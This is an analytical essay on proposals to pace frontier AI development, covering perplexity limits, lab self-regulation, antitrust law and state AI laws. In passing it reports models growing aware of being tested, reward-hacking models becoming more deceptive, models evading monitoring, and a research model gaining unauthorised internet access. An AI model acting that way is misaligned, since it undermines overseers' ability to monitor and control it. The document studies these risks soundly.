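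A law or agreement cannot limit the speed of AI development until someone decides what to measure. Amodei's first essay did not settle this, and OpenAI proposed an answer on 22 November.

### Perplexity as a speedometer

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposes that labs use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of one, and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose a test passage has three tokens, and the model gives the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The geometric mean of these probabilities is the cube root of their product, 1/64, which is 1/4. The model's perplexity is the inverse of that mean, or 4. This means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model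 that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2.

Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. It is 1.39 for the weaker model in this example and 0.69 for the better one. OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed sample of internal code excluded from training. Pachocki put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems once their loss had fallen to about 0.76. Those losses correspond to average probabilities of 37% and 47% for the correct token.

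Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.70 to 0.68, an average probability of about 50%, though he does not know what they will be. He also expects that by then today's methods of checking alignment will work less well and models will be more aware that someone is testing them. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his proposed remedy in full. Developers would commit to a common limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. This might be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Further limits would follow. Pachocki left the industry to choose the number for the first limit.

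Labs could soon reach the limit. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a trend to the figures OpenAI published, leaving out its internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A lab whose loss stood 0.06 above an agreed limit would have taken 2.7 years to reach it at the old rate, but would take less than five months at the new one. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the loss may have produced the sudden acceleration, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

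Perplexity has an advantage over a limit on computing power because it reflects gains from more efficient training methods, which let a lab build a stronger model with the same chips. Outsiders can also track it. Pachocki acknowledged that publication showed competitors where OpenAI stood, so the company gave up a little to start the discussion.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea company policy in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, said that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and suggested perplexity as a possible measure. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) observes that the essay names no outside verifier or government overseer.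 Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh on the principle, since a limit that moves only when safeguards improve would still restrain a lab whose safeguards did not. But it is a fair description of the proposal so far, which restrains nobody because it sets no numerical limit and names no outside body to enforce one.

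### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve in return and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

Loss misses much of what makes a model capable because it describes only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning, developers reward the model for good results on tasks such as writing code or solving scientific problems. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally.

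| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If labs had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, the limit would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that in OpenAI's data the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. An inspector who tracked only the loss would have concluded that AI had hardly advanced in that time, when in fact it had progressed rapidly.

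Kaplan also argues that labs could game the measure. Even without cheating, differences in how labs divide text into tokens distort it. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 70, a lab that splits the passage into 100 tokens reports 0.70 per token, and one that splits it into 125 reports 0.56. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, according to Davidmanheim, so a naive comparison would make its models look much closer to any limit. Labs could correct for this by measuring loss per character. But results would still be hard to compare, because each company also tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict.

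Deliberate gaming is harder to correct. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, say that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Suppose such a model gives a probability of one in a million to every token containing a Z, and that these tokens make up 1% of the test. Each adds 13.8 to the total, so a model that would otherwise have scored 0.70 scores about 0.83. By this measure it now appears weaker than the models that began solving open mathematical problems, though it has lost almost none of its ability. An evaluator who received only the final score would not notice the trick, though one with access to the training process probably would, because it is so crude.

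Kaplan also objects that labs that obeyed a cap on pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. A model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them by cheating, and Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became more deceptive in other settings. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warns that labs could use the waiting time to find better training methods. They might then leap ahead as soon as the limit moved.

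In the slowdown game, a limit on loss alone would let every lab pass inspection and keep racing. Inspections would make each lab more confident that its rivals were obeying the rule, but labs could obey it without slowing down.

OpenAI and Anthropic are closer on this than the exchange suggests. Pachocki had himself acknowledged that perplexity neglects later training and is hard to compare between labs, and he proposed combining it with other measurements. Kaplan wants a limit to account for models' abilities after all their training and their tendency to evade monitoring. Larsen and colleagues analysed a simple version, in which no lab trains a model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They judged it good but weaker than other pacing proposals, and think perplexity could be one part of a larger scheme. Progress can continue while perplexity holds steady, but a sudden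 fall shows that something important has changed, so perplexity would be most useful as an alarm.

### Whether the companies should set the pace

All these proposals come from people whose companies would be bound by them. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology, objected to this within a week of Amodei's first essay. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes. But he expects good intentions to give way when they conflict with Anthropic's business, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares. In his view, all the proposed steps benefit Anthropic. If the law made every company test and audit its models as Anthropic already does, it would cost Anthropic little extra and its rivals more.

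Amodei's essay gives this argument some support. He writes that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit that holds everyone to the same speed tends to protect whoever is ahead when it starts, and by Karpf's account that was Anthropic. Amodei's wider strategy of having Anthropic draw its rivals into a "race to the top" on safety has a similar difficulty. He says it works best for the leading company, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and therefore thinks they don't justify the faster race.

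Karpf objects more specifically to embedded evaluators because a company that has invited them can also send them away. Supervisors can work inside banks because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Karpf also sees a problem with pay, having seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. He argues that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees beside them will eventually apply to join them, and that the money to match those salaries will have to come from funders with a large stake in Anthropic.

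He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. The comparison only partly supports his argument. American law already required Enron to have an independent auditor, but this did not prevent the failure, because Enron chose Andersen and also paid it large consulting fees. A law that only required AI companies to admit evaluators could fail in the same way. It would also have to settle who appoints and pays the evaluators, for example by charging every frontier company a fee and having a public body hire and assign them.

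A company can keep considerable control over what outside evaluators publish, even when it gives them extensive access. METR had unusually extensive access when it studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which any speed limit on self-improvement would need to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely and reveal which findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic reasonably objected that the information could help other developers move faster. But readers have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they cannot see, and a company could use the same power to hide something embarrassing. Bank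 supervisors also keep much of what they learn confidential, but they answer to an agency that can act on it, whereas METR can only publish what Anthropic leaves in.

Amodei's defenders can reply that he asks for law as well as voluntary promises. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he had already argued in June for giving the government that power. His September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators at other frontier companies, and Amodei published his principles for legislation two months after Karpf wrote. Karpf's claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself is therefore too strong. Karpf's other claim, that Amodei favours regulation that suits Anthropic, is harder to dismiss. Amodei's support for state laws and for liability counts against it, but a legislator who starts from his five principles starts from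 Anthropic's list of problems and solutions, which is a form of agenda-setting.

The government could also act without waiting for the companies to draft a scheme. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has argued that the commission could do much more under its existing powers to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause.

The other reply is that a slowdown would give the public time to decide. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing would allow more time for the deliberation this requires. This is persuasive, because legislatures and citizens' panels can't decide much about AI if it changes again before they report. The argument also doesn't depend on Amodei's motives, since everyone would get the extra time. Yet none of his three steps or five principles is about consulting the public, and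 organised interests could use a delay too. Altman and Brockman's proposal is weaker on this point, because they defend "humanity's control over its own future" but ask the labs, rather than the public, to agree on the limits.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

By early December 2026, the firmest result was that Anthropic and OpenAI had each publicly promised to admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic's evaluators have started work. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, has announced "a pilot towards embedded evaluations with OpenAI" in a notice above its *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Both companies have published their loss curves. These steps make a later agreement easier to verify, and neither company would lose much by taking them alone.

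The slowdown is still a proposal. The labs have no common limit, no agreed milestone for lifting one, no body to judge whether a lab has reached it and no penalty for a lab that goes ahead. Pachocki was still calling for a "stopping point" in an interview published on 7 December, The Rupture Brief reports. Even if the labs chose one, either could withdraw from a voluntary limit as soon as it became a burden.

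Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, and that the company paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The pause shows that a frontier company can halt its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals. But it lasted less than two weeks and was a response to a failure in OpenAI's own containment, so it is weak evidence that the company would hold back for months to honour an agreement.

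Cotra and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's loss was falling about seven times faster in 2026 than in the years before, which suggests that development was accelerating. Labs had trained many of the models behind that trend before anyone promised anything, so it can't show that the promises failed. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* provides better evidence. The company says it would expect its numbers to change if the labs coordinated on pacing, which implies that they had not yet done so.

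Amodei says that progress will still seem fast, so a real slowdown could be hard to recognise. Suppose AI's growing part in research would have increased the yearly fall in loss from 0.156 to 0.30, but an agreement held it to 0.20. The labs would have given up a third of their potential progress, but outsiders would still see the fastest year on record and couldn't tell from the loss curve alone whether the labs were slowing down or racing.

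Better evidence would come from decisions inside the companies. An embedded evaluator could report that a lab had postponed a training run that was ready, or held back a finished model it could have sold. Anthropic proposes that outsiders track how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the work of AI agents, and how a lab divides its computing power, and it has published a first set of these figures for itself. If a lab moved a large share of its computing power from building stronger models to safety research, and kept it there while a competitor released something better, the shift would be expensive and hard to fake. To establish that the labs were slowing down together, evaluators would need the same figures from OpenAI, Google and the others, and the right to publish them even when a company objected.

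## Whether competition law allows such an agreement

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slowdown, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* claim that the four rivals illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly, and that this makes a paid subscription worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they hope to represent paying subscribers across the country.

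The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between for-profit companies control its safety. This seems at odds with claiming damages because AI is improving too slowly, but in both cases the plaintiffs object to four companies settling the matter among themselves. They don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or for an antitrust exemption.

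### What the subscribers have to prove

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. The subscribers have to prove that the companies made an agreement, that it restrained competition unreasonably, and that it injured them.

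An agreement doesn't have to be written or even explicit, but the companies must have committed themselves to a common plan. Rivals who watch one another and independently make the same choice have not broken the law. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a complaint alleging that regional telephone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories, because each could have had its own reasons for not expanding. Plaintiffs therefore usually look for leaked emails or an insider.

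The subscribers have neither. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they rely on press reports and executives' public statements to argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement "in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer, and the same-day replies from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis as the acceptances. Two days later, by Stan's account, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of policy, acknowledged that the company's joint work with Google DeepMind and Anthropic had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs say Amodei's request for a waiver shows that the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent.

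*Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) gives this theory some support. The manager of a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to make cheaper cinemas raise their prices. The Supreme Court found an illegal agreement, even without proof that the distributors had discussed it, because each had acted on the request knowing that the others had received it too.

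The distributors had changed their contracts in the way the letter asked, whereas the AI companies' public statements set no speed, date or measure of progress, so it is hard to say what any of them had to do differently on 13 September. The one definite promise was to admit embedded evaluators, which does not limit what a company sells. Musk promised nothing. The complaint is weakest on this point. Its best lead is Lehane's remark, which suggests there were private talks, and if the judge lets the case proceed, the plaintiffs can demand the companies' messages from those weeks.

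The waiver argument can also help the defence, because a company that asks for permission may not yet have acted. The request itself is lawful under *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr* (1961), which allows competitors to lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

The subscribers' case is also weak on injury. Lower quality at the same price is a recognised harm, but they would have to show that their chatbots are worse than they would have been without the alleged agreement. That would be difficult because they sued within a week of it, and OpenAI's published figures suggest that progress was accelerating that year. Their request for an injunction, a court order to stop, is stronger on this point because it requires only a threatened loss.

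Even a weak lawsuit can frighten a company, because a successful plaintiff recovers three times the loss. Suppose a slowdown reduced the value of a subscription by $1 a month for each of 10 million subscribers. After a year, the loss would be $120 million and the damages $360 million, rising by $30 million with each further month. The court could make any one defendant pay the whole sum.

The press reports of the case are from September 2026 and mention no ruling. According to Fortune, the companies had not responded to requests for comment by the day after the filing.

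### Two ways of judging an agreement

Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason. The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can answer that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit with a milder restriction. Courts skip this analysis for a few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, and treat them as illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever the justification.

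Courts usually treat agreements to limit output as illegal per se. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation from *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that such agreements are very likely to be anticompetitive. But the Court applied the rule of reason to the limits on televised college football in that case, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some things, and it still struck the limits down.

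Suppose first that OpenAI warns its rivals about a prompt that defeats the safeguards on several companies' models. Nobody has agreed to sell less, so the per se rule does not apply. Under the rule of reason, a plaintiff would struggle to show harm to competition. The companies would run a risk only if they also shared information the warning did not require, such as a release date or a planned price.

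Suppose the labs adopt a common test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. If each lab publishes its results and decides alone what to do about them, courts would apply the rule of reason and probably find the test lawful, since it helps buyers compare models. But joint standards can exclude competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a standards meeting with their own supporters to keep plastic conduit out of an electrical code, and the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. A start-up that could not afford the AI test might have a similar complaint. If the labs also promised one another not to release any model that failed, they would be agreeing to limit output, though only conditionally.

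A cap on the rate of capability gains is the hardest agreement to defend. Each lab would be promising its competitors to hold down the quality of what it sells, so a court could apply the per se rule and refuse to consider safety arguments. It might hesitate, because judges usually reserve that rule for kinds of agreement they have seen many times, and they have never seen this one. But the rule of reason would not help the labs much. The harm to competition would be easy to prove, since the purpose of the cap is to slow improvement. The labs would then need to show a benefit to competition. Their actual reason, preventing a catastrophe that would mostly hit people who are not their customers, is the strongest moral argument for a cap, but it fits poorly into a legal test that weighs effects on a market.

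Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, shows that the legal risk of a pause depends heavily on its design. He considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the other developers, who then pause similar models. They all resume once the first developer has dealt with the danger and met agreed thresholds. If each lab decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement. A formal contract between the labs risks being treated as illegal per se. Felstead finds it easier to defend an intermediate version in which each lab contracts separately with the same auditor, although one lab's failed test would still hold back another lab's product.

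He concludes that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, are also evidence of an illegal agreement. In the slowdown game, those features give a lab reason to trust its rivals. Competition law therefore poses the least legal risk to pauses that lack them, which are also the most likely to collapse.

### Public safety as a defence

An engineers' society tried a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Its code of ethics barred members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. The society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public.

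The Supreme Court would not consider whether this was true. In a passage Felstead quotes, it called the defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition generally produces better goods and services, including safer ones, and anyone who believes their industry is an exception has to persuade Congress. The Court still held this view in *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), when it unanimously rejected the argument that the association's educational mission entitled its limits on benefits for college athletes to more lenient treatment.

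AI labs defending a cap would be making almost the same argument as the engineers, that competition pushes firms to cut corners and other people get hurt. Felstead thinks a court might be more charitable to a monitored pause triggered by test results, because the risks of frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The risk to outsiders only weakly distinguishes AI from engineering, since a badly designed bridge also endangers people who didn't hire the engineer. The scale of the danger is a real difference, but the Court's reasoning in 1978 did not depend on how much damage careless engineering could do.

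The breadth of the restriction may matter more. The engineers' ban covered every project, simple or complex. If the labs paused one type of model after it failed a published test, and resumed once its developer fixed the fault, they would still compete over everything else. The Court also accepted that professional rules can sometimes promote competition, and a shared test that helps buyers identify safe models might do so. A general cap on capability could not promote competition, because the labs would adopt it to compete less. The precedent therefore applies to nearly all of Pachocki's proposal for a common limit, but it leaves room for much of the testing that would support one.

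### Ways round the problem

The labs could look for protection in three existing places, or wait for Congress to pass a new exemption.

| Route | Could it cover a cap on capability gains? | Protection from private lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Federal guidelines | Only if the agencies chose to include it | None |
| Business review letter | Only if the Justice Department accepted the plan | None |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | No | Lower damages for joint research |
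| Schiff-Banks bill | Yes, if aimed at a listed security risk | A defence that the labs would have to prove |

Until December 2024, companies could consult guidelines on collaboration between competitors that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had issued in 2000. The guidelines included "safety zones", which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes as a way for businesses to assess how likely a legal challenge was. The agencies withdrew the guidelines as unreliable for modern markets, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. In February 2026 they asked the public what should replace them. The FTC listed data sharing and algorithmic pricing among the possible subjects, and comments closed on 24 April.

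The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, asked for a safe harbour for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. ICLE wanted the agencies to restore the old protection for collaborators with a combined market share of up to 20%, and to allow 25% for joint research. An agreement large enough to slow AI much would exceed both thresholds, because one that qualified would leave at least three quarters of the market free to continue at full speed.

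Guidelines also describe only how federal agencies will use their own powers. They do not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law, as Just Security points out, and *Buist* is a private lawsuit.

A business review letter is more specific. Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. Just Security objects that this often takes months, which is too slow for researchers who have just found a vulnerability in several companies' models. Delay matters less for an agreement to slow AI development, which the labs would spend months negotiating anyway. The antitrust agencies can also respond faster, and in March 2020 they promised to answer requests about pandemic projects within a week. The greater obstacle is political, because the department would have to accept a slowdown that President Trump opposes, and a later administration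 could reverse that decision while the slowdown was still in effect.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already protects joint research. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts must judge qualifying projects by the rule of reason, and that plaintiffs can recover only their actual loss. In the subscription example, that would reduce the damages from $360 million to $120 million. However, the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Labs could rely on it to study a dangerous capability together, but not to agree to stop building models in the meantime. Felstead suggests that Congress add an exception for restrictions demonstrably linked to a particular risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a right of review.

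### What the Schiff-Banks bill would exempt

U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* on 23 July 2026, together with a House member from each party. The bill follows a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats, but goes further. One exemption from competition law would cover exchanges of information or assistance, and another would cover agreements for "delaying or otherwise limiting" the release, use, development, training or testing of AI.

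Both exemptions apply only to six kinds of risk:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with serious consequences for security or public health.
- People lose much of their ability to oversee, control or shut down an AI system.
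- AI improves itself, or helps other AI to improve, in a way that creates a substantial risk of one of these harms.
- An intruder gains access to AI that creates such a risk, or gains it on behalf of one of the four countries.

The bill covers pacing if the labs can connect it to one of these risks. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement is easy to connect. OpenAI's proposed limit on perplexity is harder, because the labs would have to give the Justice Department written notice of the "specific" risk before they began, and Pachocki does not know which capabilities lie beyond the limit. A slowdown meant to give workers or legislatures time to adapt would not qualify.

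The labs would also have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of the agreement served another purpose. That could be difficult, because a slower race saves every participant money and a plaintiff's lawyer would surely cite Amodei's remark that pacing need not sacrifice commercial advantage. The exemption is a defence, so subscribers could still sue, and the labs might have to go to trial to establish it. It would not protect any agreement the labs had made in September, because they gave no prior notice.

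The government would keep some control, because it could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the listed risks overall, for instance by letting a Chinese developer catch up. An administration that opposed a slowdown could use this argument even against labs with honest motives.

But the labs would only have to notify the Justice Department, not get its approval. The bill sets no waiting period or expiry date for their agreement and does not require outside evaluators. Officials would have to keep the notice secret, though the labs could publish it. Just Security's article, whose authors advised the sponsors, calls abuse highly unlikely because of the burden of proof and the remaining power to sue. These are fair protections against a price cartel disguised as a safety agreement. They do much less for legitimacy, since a few companies could decide how fast AI advances without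 telling anyone but one official.

### The position in Europe

An American exemption would not bind the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and its list of examples includes limits on "technical development". A cap on capability gains comes close to that wording. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover. If a company earned revenue for a full year at Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, the maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion.

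Article 101 has an exception for agreements that promote technical or economic progress, provided that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and enough competition remains. Companies could once ask the Commission to confirm that an agreement qualified. The EU abolished these individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin notes, and companies now have to judge for themselves and defend their judgement later. The Commission has since created only one soft safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors, and it covers sustainability standards.

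The European Commission can give informal guidance on new questions and can declare on its own initiative that Article 101 does not apply to an agreement, so Constantin's conclusion that Europe cannot grant a waiver is slightly too strong. However, companies have no right to such a declaration, and informal guidance does not bind a court.

European judges have been somewhat more willing than American ones to consider the public interest. In *Wouters* (2002), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a Dutch rule that prohibited lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants, because the bar could reasonably think the rule necessary for the proper practice of law. But in its 2023 judgment on football's proposed Super League, the court held that this reasoning does not apply to agreements whose object is to restrict competition. An agreement to cap technical development would probably have that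 object. The political climate is also unfavourable. Amodei thinks unrestrained competition adds to the danger, but Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* attributes nearly the opposite view to Europe's top competition enforcer.

### The dispute over an exemption

Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated in November whether a coordinated slowdown needs special protection or counts as ordinary safety cooperation. Felstead thinks the legal risk is real because a lab's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, class actions and state attorneys general who can sue whatever the federal government decides. He argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) that the mere possibility of a case can deter useful work, even if the fear is unfounded. He still opposes a general exemption for AI labs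 because he thinks suspicion of agreements between competitors is justified.

Evan Miller, of the law firm V&E, is less worried. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer some protection. The two views are compatible for much of what the labs might do, since existing law probably permits most warnings and many common tests. Felstead's concern applies most strongly to a pause.

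Others doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a "ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks to use until "real leadership arrives in Washington". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits among themselves, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration later called the request "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

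Companies can sincerely ask for both regulation and an exemption, because a law takes time and an exemption could allow a slowdown in the meantime. But if the law never followed, the companies would be left to write the rules themselves. The scope of the exemption also matters, because permission to talk is much easier to justify than permission to agree on a limit. In his essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, whereas Law360 describes companies approaching Congress and regulators about a "broad exemption" that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

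The conditions the companies would accept are better evidence of their motives than their essays. A lab that mainly wanted time for safety work should be able to accept an expiry date, public notices and a government official at the discussions. A lab that wanted to protect its lead would resist a rule that let newcomers keep growing until they reached the frontier.

The labs could hold useful talks without an exemption from competition law. They could invite officials, publish the minutes, keep prices and release dates off the agenda, and let each company make its own decisions. Such talks might produce a common test or a shared measure of capability, but a binding cap would be legally risky, so each lab would still have to guess what the others would do.

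Opinion on the exemption does not divide neatly by party. The bill's sponsors include Democrats and Republicans, and its critics' suspicions appear both in the *Washington Monthly*, a liberal magazine, and in a Republican administration. Ferguson does not oppose all cooperation between competitors, since he dissented when the FTC voted to withdraw the old guidelines. The sceptics share a distrust of a few very large companies. On this question, concentrated economic power is a more obvious obstacle than polarisation, and narrowing the exemption would answer more of the objections than winning over either party.

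Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when their models reach specified thresholds. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. Elected legislators would also have set the limit. He considers action by Congress the least likely remedy in the near term, but state legislatures also have some power to act. Under *Parker v. Brown* (1943) and later cases, the Sherman Act does not apply to restraints on competition that a state imposes, or to private ones that it clearly authorises and actively supervises. A state could therefore order AI companies within its jurisdiction to slow down without a federal waiver, unless another federal law prevented it.

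## State AI laws and the attempts to override them

By December 2026 no state had ordered AI companies to slow down. California came closest in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted milder laws that require frontier companies to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. These were the first binding American rules written to address the catastrophic risks of frontier models. President Trump and Republican leaders in Congress have tried several times to preempt state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law.

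### The bill Newsom vetoed

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, describes what SB 1047 by Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, would have required. Before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut the whole system down. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm. Outside auditors would have checked compliance under standards set by a new state board, and operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first offence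 and 30% for a repeat offence.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included Elon Musk, the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. Anthropic asked for changes and, after Wiener made many of them, told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

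Newsom objected in his veto message that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on firmer evidence, and he commissioned a group of experts to provide it. But a year later he signed SB 53, which also covers only the largest models and applies most of its requirements only to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue. The focus on size therefore can't have been his decisive objection. By then he had the experts' report and a bill that required much less.

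SB 53 contained no release ban, no state board, no shutdown requirement and no checks on the customers of computing clusters. Wiener made further concessions in September 2025 "to address opposition concerns", according to the committee's analysis. He removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Developers also no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use only internally, and instead had to send the state confidential summaries.

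### Three similar laws

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An industry-funded super PAC later opposed the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, when he ran for Congress. Governor Kathy Hochul, also a Democrat, complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She signed it on 19 December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law, according to Davis Polk. She signed their amendments in March 2026.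 These cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

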